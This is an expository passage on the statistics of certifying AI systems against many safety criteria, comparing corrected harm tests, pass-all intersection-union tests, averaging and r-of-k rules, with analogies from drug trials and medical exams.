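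A useless change has several chances to look good on the success metrics, so the team divides α by the number of success metrics. Spotify describes these as the only metrics that offer multiple chances to "win". The guardrails all have to pass, so their α is not divided. An AI developer could use the same rule for a new model that has to improve on at least one of five skills and stay within 20 safety thresholds. The developer would divide α by five for the skill tests and leave it unchanged for the safety tests.

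The same reasoning applies when an auditor tries to refute a developer's claim. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) considers a vendor whose classifier can decline to answer when it is unsure. The vendor claims that at least one of the classifier's settings answers 90% of inputs with an error rate of at most 10%. To refute this, the auditor must show that every setting falls short. If the claim is true, some setting meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if the test of that setting errs. The auditor therefore needs no correction for the number of settings, but refuting a false claim requires more data when there are more settings.

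### The dispute over correction in AI evaluation

Recent papers on AI evaluation seem to disagree about whether to correct for the number of criteria. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test, in which the evaluator must show that the model succeeds at the dangerous task less often than a set threshold. For evaluations of several capabilities, they derive two corrections, Bonferroni's and one based on a method by the statistician R. J. Simes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a joint release decision needs no correction for the number of criteria.

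Both results are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A developer who reports on 20 capabilities and wants readers to be able to rely on each finding of "absent" separately should correct for multiple testing, but a regulator who approves a model only if all 20 are absent can test each one at the full α.

Simes' method is a particularly poor fit for the regulator's decision. In its original form, it tests whether all the hypotheses in a set are true. If each hypothesis is that one capability exceeds its threshold, a rejection shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, whereas the regulator needs to know that all of them are.

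A pass-all decision remains valid after correction, but the tests become stricter than the evaluator intended. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues with eight criteria, correction cut the approval rate of a safe model from 69.4% to 15.7%. Correction also makes the standard of proof for one hazard depend on how many others are on the list. Adding a criterion on defamation would raise the standard for weapon instructions, and a developer could lower it by persuading the regulator to merge two criteria.

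A regulator who finds a 5% chance of a false pass too high can choose a smaller α. With α at 1%, each criterion in the running example needs 4,603 clean uses, however many criteria there are.

All this applies to a single system that the developer fixed before testing began. If the developer submits several candidates and releases any that passes, there are several chances for an unsafe one to pass, so the evaluator has to correct for the number of candidates.

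### Correcting a test for harm makes it more lenient

If an evaluator presumes that a system is safe and blocks it only on significant evidence of harm, adding criteria makes a safe system more likely to be blocked, because a false alarm on any one criterion is enough. If a system were exactly at all 20 thresholds and each of 20 independent harm tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Cutting each test's chance to 0.25% (5% divided by 20) protects the developer by keeping the overall chance below 5%. But each test then needs much stronger evidence of harm to block a system, so more unsafe systems pass.

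In the running example, a system exactly at a threshold would produce about three violations in 2,995 uses. A harm test at the 5% level blocks a system with seven or more violations, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 criteria raises that cutoff to ten. Nine violations on one criterion, an observed rate three times the threshold, would then not block the system. If a system's true violation rate is twice the threshold on one criterion and zero on the others, it passes the uncorrected harm tests about 61% of the time, the corrected ones about 92%, and the intersection-union test 0.25%.

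Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by testing their simulated model update on 1, 8 and 32 criteria, with 512 examples per criterion and 20,000 trials for each number of criteria. On each example, the update did either 0.2 better or 0.2 worse than the current model, and the tolerance was an average loss of 0.02. They made the update slightly harmful on one criterion, with a true average loss of 0.022, and clearly better than the current model on the others. The table shows how often each rule released the update.

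| Release rule | 1 criterion | 8 criteria | 32 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only on detected harm, with Bonferroni correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release if every observed average is within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Intersection-union test at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Intersection-union test with Bonferroni correction | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The rise from 92.7% to 99.7% comes from the correction. An update exactly at the tolerance would do better than the current model on about 230 of the 512 examples, and the harmful update did so on about 228 on average. With one criterion, the harm test blocks an update that does better on about 211 examples or fewer. With 32 criteria, the correction lowers that cutoff to about 196. The intersection-union test requires about 250 regardless of the number of criteria. The other criteria almost never blocked the harmful update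 under any of these rules, because it did so well on them.

The same correction has opposite effects in the first and last rows of the table because it requires stronger evidence from whichever side has the burden of proof. It protects the developer when the evaluator has to prove harm, and the public when the developer has to prove safety.

Correlation between criteria barely changed these results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 criteria and let some or all of the examples share the same random variation across criteria. The harmful update passed the intersection-union test in 2.8% to 2.9% of trials and the harm test in 99.7% to 99.8%.

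The simulated update was only just over the limit, which makes harm especially hard to detect. Larger harms can also go undetected when measurements are noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate an example in which the true loss is 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.10. A harm test at the 5% significance level releases that model 56% of the time, while a test that requires proof of safety releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Correcting the harm test for 20 criteria would raise the 56% release rate to about 90%, if none of the other criteria blocked the model.

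Harm tests can still be useful alongside safety tests, because a test that can only block a release cannot raise the chance of a false pass. Spotify, for example, also monitors its success and guardrail metrics for deterioration. The danger comes from using harm tests alone and counting a failure to detect harm as a pass.

### A corrected search for harm at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used a corrected test for harm to assess whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological threats. The 100 participants were 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each of these groups, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Every participant worked on five tasks, and the researchers compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, including accuracy and completeness.

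Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy, on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The researchers tested each measure, task and level of expertise separately and applied a Bonferroni correction, after which none of the differences was statistically significant. Five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower a 5% significance threshold to 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that.

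Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in a critique of the study that the correction was unnecessary and understated the risk. In his view, Bonferroni corrections are for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas the main question here was obviously whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from such small groups cannot rule out an effect.

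His second point holds whether or not the correction was appropriate. The first is harder to settle, because a single uncorrected test is convincing only if the researchers chose it before seeing the data. Marcus called for a larger follow-up with one test registered in advance. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the tasks were independent coin flips. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were probably correlated, which would make that outcome more likely to occur by chance.

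OpenAI called the increase inconclusive and did not present the result as proof of safety. It warned that common statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a danger may do far more harm. To show that GPT-4 was safe on this criterion, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable increase in accuracy beforehand and show that the upper confidence bound on the increase was below it. They had not set such a limit, and wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

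## How much more often does a safe system fail?

A safe system fails far more often as the evaluator adds criteria, because each new test is another chance to fail by bad luck. The probability of a false pass stays at or below α however many criteria there are, so the extra errors all consist of failing safe systems. In the running example, a system ten times safer than every threshold requires gets a certificate only about once in 400 attempts.

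### Multiplying the power of the tests

Suppose a system meets all K thresholds, and each test has a power of 1 − β for this system. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes them all is

(1 − β)^K.

Clinical trial planners call the probability of passing every test *conjunctive power*. *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* (2026) takes the term from a 2007 paper by Senn and Bretz.

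If the tests are not independent, the probability that a safe system passes all of them depends on how their results vary together. It can't be higher than the power of the weakest test, because the system has to pass that test too. It also can't be lower than 1 − Kβ, because the chance of failing at least one test is at most the sum of the chances of failing each one, which is the same reasoning as in the Bonferroni correction.

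| Criteria | Power of each test | Passes all, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% | 90% |

A safe system is least likely to pass every test when the tests' errors never coincide. If each of ten tests wrongly fails a safe system in 10% of runs, and no two do so in the same run, then exactly one test fails it in every run, so the system never passes all ten.

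For a safe system to have an 80% chance of passing every test, the evaluator needs a power of about 89% on each of two independent tests, 97.8% on each of ten, or 98.9% on each of 20. Without assuming independence, 20 tests need only slightly more power, because 99% on each guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing them all, however the results are related.

### A safe system in the running example

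The evaluator tests each of 20 criteria on 2,995 uses and accepts no violations. A system that violates each criterion once in 10,000 uses is ten times safer than the thresholds require. It passes one test with probability (1 − 0.0001)^2,995, or 74.1%, and all 20 with probability 0.25%. A system a hundred times safer than required passes each test 97% of the time, but all 20 only 55% of the time. A system would have to be almost 1,200 times safer than required to have a 95% chance of a certificate.

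These figures can be calculated more quickly from the expected number of violations. With an acceptance number of zero, the system passes only if the evaluator observes no violations in the 59,900 uses. At a rate of one violation in 10,000 uses, the evaluator should expect about six, so the probability of observing none is about e^(−6), or 0.25%.

The chance of passing therefore depends on the sum of the violation rates, and a few criteria with high rates can make up most of that sum. If a system violates one criterion once in 10,000 uses and each of the other 19 once in a million, it passes 70% of the time, and the first criterion accounts for about 84% of its risk.

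This rule can certify unsafe systems more often than safe ones. A system that barely exceeds one threshold and never violates the other 19 criteria would produce about three violations in the whole test, half as many as the safe system. It gets a certificate 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for the safe one. An evaluator who received equal numbers of both would certify about 20 unsafe systems for every safe one, even though α is 5%, as intended.

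### Allowing a few violations on each criterion

The evaluator can correct this by raising the acceptance number (the number of violations allowed) and enlarging the sample to keep α at 5%. The table shows the effect for the system that is ten times safer than every threshold.

| Acceptance number | Uses per criterion | Passes one test | Passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 0.25% |
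| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97.4% | 59% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99.2% | 85% |
| 4 | 9,154 | 99.7% | 95% |

The last plan takes about three times as many uses as the first, 183,080 instead of 59,900, and the safe system now passes about 95% of the time. This pass rate hardly depends on whether the tests are independent, because each test wrongly fails the safe system only about 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the 20 does so is at most about 5%. The unsafe system that barely exceeds one threshold still has a 5% chance of passing.

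The threshold and α are the same in every row, so accepting four violations of a rule against weapon instructions does not lower the standard.

A zero-violation rule needs the fewest samples because each violation raises the upper confidence bound, and the evaluator has to offset it with more violation-free uses. It also produces the most false fails of any plan in the table, because even a safe system commits an occasional violation, and a single one fails it. The plan with 9,154 uses allows up to four violations, while a system at the threshold would commit about nine on average. Four violations is an observed rate of 0.044%, more than four times the safe system's true rate, so the safe system would have to be quite unlucky to commit more than four.

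Testing more without raising the acceptance number makes false fails more common. If the evaluator ran 9,154 uses per criterion and still accepted no violations, the same safe system would pass a single test 40% of the time and all 20 about once in 90 million attempts. Under a zero-violation rule, testing more than the minimum only lowers a developer's chance of passing.

Inspectors of measuring instruments face the same trade-off. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) examines sampling plans for a European directive under which a batch with 7% defective instruments may pass at most 5% of the time. An inspector can meet that requirement by checking 50 instruments and rejecting the batch if any are defective, but this also rejects 39.5% of batches in which only 1% of instruments are defective. For 95% of its batches to pass under this plan, a manufacturer would need a defect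 rate of about 0.1%. The smallest plan that complies checks 42 instruments and rejects 34.4% of batches with 1% defective.

### How the cost grows with more criteria and smaller margins

Zhang and colleagues give a general formula for the sample that each criterion needs. It uses three quantities besides K and α:

- γ is the *safety margin*, the distance between the system's true average result and the limit.
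- W is the width of the range in which a single measurement can fall.
- F is the highest probability of a false fail that the evaluator will accept for the system as a whole.

A sufficient sample size for each criterion is then

n ≥ W² / (2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/F))².

The K appears because the formula divides F equally among the K tests, so that their error probabilities add up to no more than F. The chance that an average strays a given distance from its true value falls exponentially as the sample grows, so each test can reach the smaller error probability of F/K with a sample that grows only with the logarithm of K. The margin affects the sample size more than K does. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

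In the simulated model updates of Zhang and colleagues, W is 0.4 and the safe update has a margin of 0.03. With α and F both at 5%, the formula gives about 1,070 examples for one criterion and about 1,620 per criterion for 32, roughly 50% more. Shrinking the margin to 0.003 would multiply both numbers by 100.

In the simulation, approval of the safe update fell steeply as criteria were added and the sample per criterion stayed fixed. With 512 examples per criterion, the update passed the intersection-union test in 96% of trials with one criterion, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 128 examples, the figures were 48%, 0.4% and zero. But with 2,048 examples, the update passed in nearly every trial, even with 32 criteria.

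The formula greatly overstates the sample size needed for rare violations because it relies on the Hoeffding bound. Counting violations directly requires much smaller samples, but the sample size follows a similar pattern. The next table applies that method to the running example's threshold of one in 1,000, with α at 5% and a 95% chance that the safe system passes every test.

| True violation rate on every criterion | Uses needed with 1 criterion | Uses needed per criterion with 20 |
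|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the threshold | about 6,300 | 9,154 |
| A fifth of the threshold | about 9,150 | about 15,700 |
| Half the threshold | about 31,400 | about 56,000 |
| Nine tenths of the threshold | about 1 million | about 1.9 million |

An evaluator who tests 20 criteria instead of one needs less than twice the sample for each criterion, but has to collect 20 such samples. The sample per criterion grows by a factor of about 200 when the system's true rate rises from a tenth of the threshold to nine tenths.

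A system exactly at a threshold has a 5% chance of passing by design, and one just under it has only a slightly better chance unless the sample is very large. A system just under all 20 thresholds will therefore almost never get a certificate. Its developer would do better to make it safer than to pay for more tests.

Engineers who test heart valves for fatigue work under the same constraint. According to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), the chance of a successful test depends mainly on how far the part's true reliability exceeds the target. Standard practice fixes the risk of passing an unreliable part, while the company running the test decides how much risk of failing a good part it will accept. An AI regulator could likewise set the thresholds and α and let each developer choose how large a sample to pay for.

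A test can also be so small that no system could pass it. Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks to read handwritten digits and allowed an update to lose at most three percentage points of accuracy on any digit. The final test had only 35 to 37 images per digit, so its margin of error was about 41 points. For a digit that the old network read correctly more than 90% of the time, even a perfect update could not have shown enough improvement to pass. All ten proposed updates failed, including five from a second round in which the proposals were, on average, slightly more accurate than the old network.

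### What drug regulation learned from co-primary endpoints

Drug trials have long faced this problem. An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial measures, and a drug must succeed on every one of its *co-primary* endpoints. In 2003 the American drug industry's trade association set up a team to study them. The team's report, *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007), called the loss of power the "reverse multiplicity problem". It reverses the ordinary multiplicity problem, in which several chances to succeed produce too many false successes, because here a drug has several chances to fail.

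The regulators' rule is the intersection-union test, which requires every endpoint to reach significance at the one-sided 2.5% level, however many there are. Offen and colleagues list two required endpoints for Alzheimer's disease and asthma, three or more for migraine, acne and glaucoma, and often ten or more for vaccines. They calculated how much this rule reduces the chance of passing when each endpoint alone has a power of 80%, for low and high correlations between the endpoints' results.

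| Co-primary endpoints | Chance of success at correlation 0.2 | Chance of success at correlation 0.8 | Sample needed to restore 80%, at 0.2 | Sample needed to restore 80%, at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 73% | 1.29 times | 1.17 times |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 1.46 times | 1.27 times |
| 9 | 25% | 58% | 1.91 times | 1.48 times |

A trial that needs 100 patients per group for one endpoint needs 146 for three endpoints with a correlation of 0.2. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives a similar example, in which the number of participants per group rises from 64 for one endpoint to 83 for two.

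These increases are smaller than the threefold increase in the running example because the starting points and targets differ. Drug trials start with 80% power per endpoint, and the increases in the table restore 80% power overall. The running example starts at 74% per criterion, has 20 criteria and aims for 95%.

An intuitive way to plan a trial is to calculate the sample size needed for each endpoint separately and use the largest. *Power and sample size for clinical trials* (2005) found that the resulting sample is often too small, especially when the drug's expected effects on the endpoints are similar in size. If one effect is much weaker than the others, a sample large enough to detect it gives the other endpoints more than enough power. The equivalent in an AI test is a system with one criterion near its threshold and the rest far below theirs.

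The FDA advises sponsors with two co-primary endpoints to aim for a power of about 90% on each, so that the trial as a whole has at least 80%. It also advises them to think carefully before using more than two. Offen and colleagues recommend using a single endpoint where possible. For migraine they suggest freedom from pain, since patients rank pain relief above relief from the other symptoms. Safety evaluators have less room to cut criteria. They can merge two that cover nearly the same hazard, but dropping one that covers a separate hazard leaves that hazard unchecked.

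### The dispute over raising α

Drug companies have also asked regulators to relax the test on each endpoint. False passes are most likely when a drug does nothing for one endpoint and works extremely well on the others, a case Offen and colleagues consider unrealistic for most drugs. They proposed averaging the error rate over more plausible cases, which would raise the significance level for each endpoint from 2.5% to between about 3% and 10%.

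In *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) call the present rule "punitive". They simulated a small trial with two moderately correlated outcomes, each tested at 5%. When the drug had no effect on either, the trial wrongly succeeded only 0.7% of the time. They argue that regulators should raise the significance level until the error rate matches that of a trial with one outcome. For two outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, this would mean raising the one-sided level from 2.5% to about 11%.

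The FDA calls such increases "not acceptable" because they would weaken the evidence for an effect on each aspect of the disease. Another simulation by Dickson and colleagues supports the FDA's position. When the drug worked on one outcome and did nothing for the other, the trial succeeded 5% of the time, which was the α of each test. A higher α would let more such drugs through.

The argument for relaxing α leads to an absurd result when there are 20 safety criteria. If the 20 tests are independent, each could have an α of 86%, and a system barely over all 20 thresholds would still have only a 5% chance of passing them all. But a system that was dangerous in only one respect, which is a realistic case for AI, would then be certified up to 86% of the time.

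Offen and colleagues also report a worry that if α rose with each added endpoint, companies could game the rule by adding endpoints on which they expected to do well. To prevent this, the team allowed no increase for endpoints that a company adds itself.

### When correlation between criteria helps

In drug trials, results on different endpoints are correlated partly because they come from the same patients. In the running example, each criterion has its own independent sample, so the tests are independent too. They remain independent even if one training method made the system safe on all 20 criteria. The violation rates may then be similar, but an unlucky draw in one sample does not make an unlucky draw in another more likely.

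An evaluator can create correlation by scoring the same outputs on several criteria. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 32 criteria and 512 examples per criterion. The safe update passed 24% of the time when the criteria shared no random variation, 63% when they shared half of it and 96% when they shared all of it, which matches the approval rate for a single criterion.

Their simulation made good and bad results coincide as much as possible, but real violations may overlap less. For example, an answer that helps with a violent crime may also break a rule on weapons, but it is unlikely to leak someone's medical records as well. Suppose the evaluator scores one sample of 2,995 outputs on all 20 criteria and accepts no violations. If every bad output violated all 20 criteria, the system ten times safer than the thresholds would pass 74% of the time. If no output violated more than one criterion,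 it would pass only 0.25% of the time, the same as with 20 separate samples.

A planner who relies on correlation must also estimate it. *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* proposes a method for trials that measure the time until an event, such as death or relapse, where correlation is hard to summarise. If the estimate is too high, the sample will be too small and a good drug will fail more often than planned. An evaluator without a good estimate can set β at F/K for each test, which keeps the false-fail rate at or below F however the tests are related.

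### False alarms by the grader

All these figures assume a grader that never flags a harmless output. If the grader wrongly flags one output in 10,000, the running example produces about six false violations in 59,900 uses. A system that never violated anything would then pass only 0.25% of the time, the same as a system with a real violation rate of one in 10,000 on every criterion and a perfect grader. The system with no violations would pass 95% of the time only if the grader wrongly flagged at most one in about 1.2 million outputs.

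A higher acceptance number lets a system pass despite some false alarms. With 9,154 uses per criterion and four violations allowed, the perfect system passes 95% of the time even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The system that is ten times safer than the thresholds also produces real violations, so false alarms reduce its chance of passing from 95% to about 45%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the evaluator would get about 92 false alarms per criterion, and no system would pass.

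One remedy is the correction for grader errors that Feng and colleagues use. Whether a safe system passes then depends on which outputs the grader happens to see and how accurately a set of human labels happens to measure the grader's errors. The correction requires many outputs when false alarms outnumber violations. The grader in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag 1.09% of outputs from a system at the threshold and 1% from a system with no violations. Distinguishing these two systems with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 140,000 outputs for a single criterion, even if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly.

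Checking the flags by hand takes much less work, since 2,995 uses would produce only about 30 false flags per criterion. But a reviewer who looks only at flagged outputs can remove violations from the count and can't add the ones the grader missed. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of the real violations the grader flagged, the evaluator needs 11% more uses to keep the same upper bound.

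## Would averaging the scores or allowing a few misses help?

Averaging scores across criteria, or letting a system miss a few, would make false fails rarer. But either change could allow a system that badly exceeds one threshold to be certified. Both work better when several tests measure the same requirement, because a failed test may then reflect only measurement error.

### What an average gains and what it hides

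Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. If K results have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √K, which is about 4.5 for 20 results.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example limits only the average violation rate across the 20 criteria, again to one in 1,000. With the same 59,900 uses, the evaluator can accept up to 46 violations in total and keep α at 5%. A system ten times safer than required would commit about six, so it would practically always pass, compared with 0.25% of the time under the pass-all rule.

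However, the certificate is now weaker. A system that violates one criterion in 1.9% of uses and never violates the other 19 has an average violation rate of 0.095%, which meets the limit even though one rate is 19 times its threshold. In a test of 59,900 uses, this system would pass only about 8% of the time because its average is so close to the limit, but it would pass a larger test more often. A system that violates only one criterion, in 1% of uses, would pass the 59,900-use test more than 99% of the time, even though that rate is ten times the threshold. Under the pass-all rule, its chance of passing is about one in 12 trillion.

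Giving the most dangerous criteria more weight does not remove the problem. If weapon instructions had half the total weight, a system could still give them at twice the permitted rate, and the limits on the other criteria would become looser. With equal weights, an average protects every criterion only if the limit on the average is 20 times lower, at 0.005%. The system that is ten times safer than required would then fail, because its average is 0.01%.

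*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested models on 11 broad safety categories and found that those with nearly identical overall rates of unsafe answers may fail in substantially different categories. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of models on disguised Chinese prompts changed from one risk category to another. The model with the best overall score may therefore not be the safest on a particular hazard. The score for a broad category is also an average and can hide a weak subcategory, so a pass-all rule protects only against hazards that have their own criterion.

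Averages are still useful for comparing systems. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for deciding whether a bank may rely on an AI system, uses a weighted average to rank candidates but a pass-all rule to approve them. A system gets full approval only if, for every metric, the cautious end of the confidence interval meets the threshold. The bank's business and risk staff agree on the thresholds before they see the results.

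### Evidence from educational testing

Universities face the same choice when they decide whether students must pass every course or only reach a certain average. *Testing in Higher Education* compared the two rules in simulations based on the grades of 821 first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. Each simulated student had a true grade in every course and an observed grade that included random error. Grades ran from 1 to 10.

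The table gives the results for a required grade of 5.5, averaged over different numbers of tests, levels of test quality and correlations between courses. False fails are the share of qualified students who failed, and false passes are the share of unqualified students who passed. The last two columns cover only the simulations without retakes.

| Rule | False fails | False passes | False fails, no retakes | False passes, no retakes |
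|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 5% | 30% |
| Average of 5.5 and at least 4 in every course | 14% | 41% | 32% | 12% |
| Average of 5.5 and at least 5 in every course | 26% | 29% | 49% | 7% |
| At least 5.5 in every course | 31% | 21% | 55% | 5% |

Stricter minimum grades reduced false passes and increased false fails at every step. But the rows are not directly comparable, because each uses a different standard for who is qualified. A student with a true average of 6 and a true grade of 3 in statistics is qualified under the average rule but not under the pass-all rule. If statistics were mandatory, passing this student would be another false pass, which is not counted in the 62%.

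Students who passed were also more likely to be qualified under the average rule (95%) than under the pass-all rule (68%), judged by each rule's own standard. This is because few students had a true average below 5.5, while many had at least one true grade below 5.5.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied an exam at Heidelberg's medical faculty in which 147 students had to pass each of three tests, two written and one practical. From the scores and each test's reliability, they estimated that 2.3% of the students fell short of the standard in at least one part. On a first attempt, 17% of these unqualified students would pass, and 3.5% of the qualified ones would fail. Because nearly all the students were qualified, only 36% of those who failed would be below the standard.

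These false-pass rates are often well above 5% because exam boards commonly set the pass mark at the required standard. A student just below the standard passes a single test almost half the time. The evaluator in the running example limits that risk to 5% but fails more safe systems as a result.

One problem with pass-all exams is that each added part gives a candidate another chance to be a borderline case. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, classed people as unreliably sorted if shifting their scores by 0.2 standard deviations could change the overall verdict. Someone who clearly failed one scale did not count, even if another score was close to its cutoff. The share of people unreliably sorted was about 9% with one scale, 16% with two uncorrelated scales and as much as 25% with four. With two scales correlated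 at 0.85, it was 10%. An AI system whose violation rates are all far below their thresholds would avoid this problem if the samples were large enough.

### Can strong evidence on one criterion offset doubt about another?

*Testing in Higher Education* cites a 1962 proof that, if scores contain errors, requiring a minimum score on each test is not the best way to find the people who truly meet every minimum.

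Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% sure that a system meets two criteria, and the evidence on each is independent. Being 97.5% sure of each would be enough, since 0.975 × 0.975 is just over 0.95. But the system would also qualify if the evaluator were 96% sure of one and 99.5% sure of the other, because the product is about 95.5%. That system would fail under a rule that required 97.5% on each criterion.

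This kind of compensation is much safer than averaging violation rates. If the evaluator requires 95% certainty that the system meets every criterion, each criterion must have at least a 95% probability of being met, however good the others look. A system that clearly exceeds one threshold therefore cannot pass.

The probabilities are hard to get and, unlike α, depend on what the evaluator considered plausible before the test. If the evaluator also assumes that systems good at protecting privacy tend to be good at refusing weapon requests, that could raise the estimated safety of a system trained only to protect privacy.

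### Is a missed test a broken requirement?

Medical examiners often combine an average with a minimum number of passes. The test that the UK's General Medical Council uses for doctors trained abroad usually has 16 stations, each with a short practical task. A candidate needs a high enough overall mark and must pass a minimum number of stations, usually nine or ten. According to *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021), such a minimum is usually meant to stop candidates from making up for many poor stations with a few excellent ones.

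Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, analysed 32,234 attempts at the UK exam. In 5.9% of attempts, the candidate reached the overall mark but failed because they passed too few stations. The figure would have been 10.6% under an older rule that always required ten of 16 stations. Homer's data do not show which of these candidates were competent, so it is unclear whether replacing the older rule reduced errors or only made the exam easier.

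A candidate can pass this exam after failing six stations. That is reasonable if each station is an imperfect measure of general competence, since a good doctor may do badly on one by chance, but not if one of the failed stations is the only check on a skill every doctor must have.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 test suites to find out whether an AI system gives weapon instructions. If each suite sometimes fails a safe system, one failure alongside 19 passes is weak evidence that the system is unsafe. But if each suite covers a separate requirement, a good result on defamation is no reason to overlook a bad one on weapons.

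Allowing one missed criterion would also do little to help safe systems pass in the running example. If 19 passes out of 20 were enough, the system that is ten times safer than required would pass about 2% of the time instead of 0.25%. A system that gave weapon instructions on every request but never violated the other 19 criteria would always pass. Raising the acceptance number within each criterion's test differs from allowing a missed criterion because the evaluator enlarges the sample to keep α at 5%.

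### A model for several tests of one requirement

In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how many misses a developer can tolerate when all the tests measure the same requirement. Each candidate model is either acceptable or unacceptable, and each takes k tests. Under an *r-of-k rule*, the developer releases a model that passes at least r of them. A pass-all rule is the case where r equals k.

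The result depends on how often the tests err and on whether they tend to err together:

- The *miss rate* is the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that an acceptable candidate fails a given test.
- The *latent correlation* measures how strongly the tests err together. In the model, a candidate passes a test if a hidden score exceeds a cutoff. Part of that score is the same on every test and part is random. For an unacceptable candidate, the shared part represents how well its flaw hides from the whole set of tests.

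The latent correlation applies separately among acceptable candidates and among unacceptable ones. It is not the correlation between benchmark scores across all models, which can be high just because some models are better than others.

Pollanen judges a rule by its *precision*, the probability that a released candidate is acceptable, and by the share of acceptable candidates it keeps. The main example has 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones, and each test has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With eight independent tests and a pass-all rule, an unacceptable candidate passes with probability 0.3^8, or about 0.0066%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. The developer can expect to release about 6.6 acceptable candidates and 0.066 unacceptable ones, for a precision of 99%.

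If the tests err together, reaching 99% takes many more of them.

| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99% precision under pass-all | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

If several correlated tests miss a flaw, the next one probably will too, so each extra test removes few of the remaining unacceptable candidates but may still reject acceptable ones. Pollanen proves that, in this model, adding tests under a pass-all rule can bring precision as close to 100% as the developer likes, but the share of acceptable candidates that pass falls towards zero.

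With independent tests, tolerating misses avoids most of this loss. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 gives more than 99% precision and keeps nearly every acceptable candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36%. If the tests have a correlation of 0.1, reaching 99% precision requires 19 passes out of 20, and the developer keeps 74% of acceptable candidates. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 gives only 86% precision. With 80 tests at that correlation, the developer can reach 99% only by requiring all 80 passes, which rejects 72% of acceptable candidates.

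Tests for an r-of-k rule should measure the same requirement but have different weaknesses. For example, if one AI grader scores twenty sets of prompts, it may miss the same kinds of violations in all of them.

Correlation does not weaken a pass-all rule in this way when each criterion has its own test at an α of 5%, because each test is enough on its own to limit the risk for its criterion. Pollanen's tests each miss 30% of unacceptable candidates, so the developer relies on different tests to catch different unacceptable candidates.

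### How much depends on the pool of candidates?

The largest numbers in Pollanen's table come partly from the assumption that unacceptable candidates outnumber acceptable ones by 100 to one. An evaluator who only wants to pass at most 5% of unacceptable candidates needs far fewer tests. With 20 independent tests and the same error rates, requiring ten passes is enough to meet that limit. According to Pollanen's figures, at a correlation of 0.3, requiring 15 passes out of 20 lets through 4.5% of unacceptable candidates and keeps 97% of acceptable ones.

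That 4.5% is an average over all unacceptable candidates, so it is a weaker guarantee than α, which limits the risk for every system over the threshold. In the model, a candidate whose flaw is two standard deviations harder to detect than average would pass at least 15 of the 20 tests about 60% of the time.

Pollanen also works through a case in which a developer misjudges the correlation. A training run has produced 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and ten of them are acceptable. The developer uses 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a latent correlation of 0.2.

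| Rule | True correlation | Precision | Expected false releases | Acceptable checkpoints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2 | 94% | 0.4 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 | 79% | 2.3 | 86% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 62% | 4.3 | 69% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 | 40% | 12.8 | 86% |

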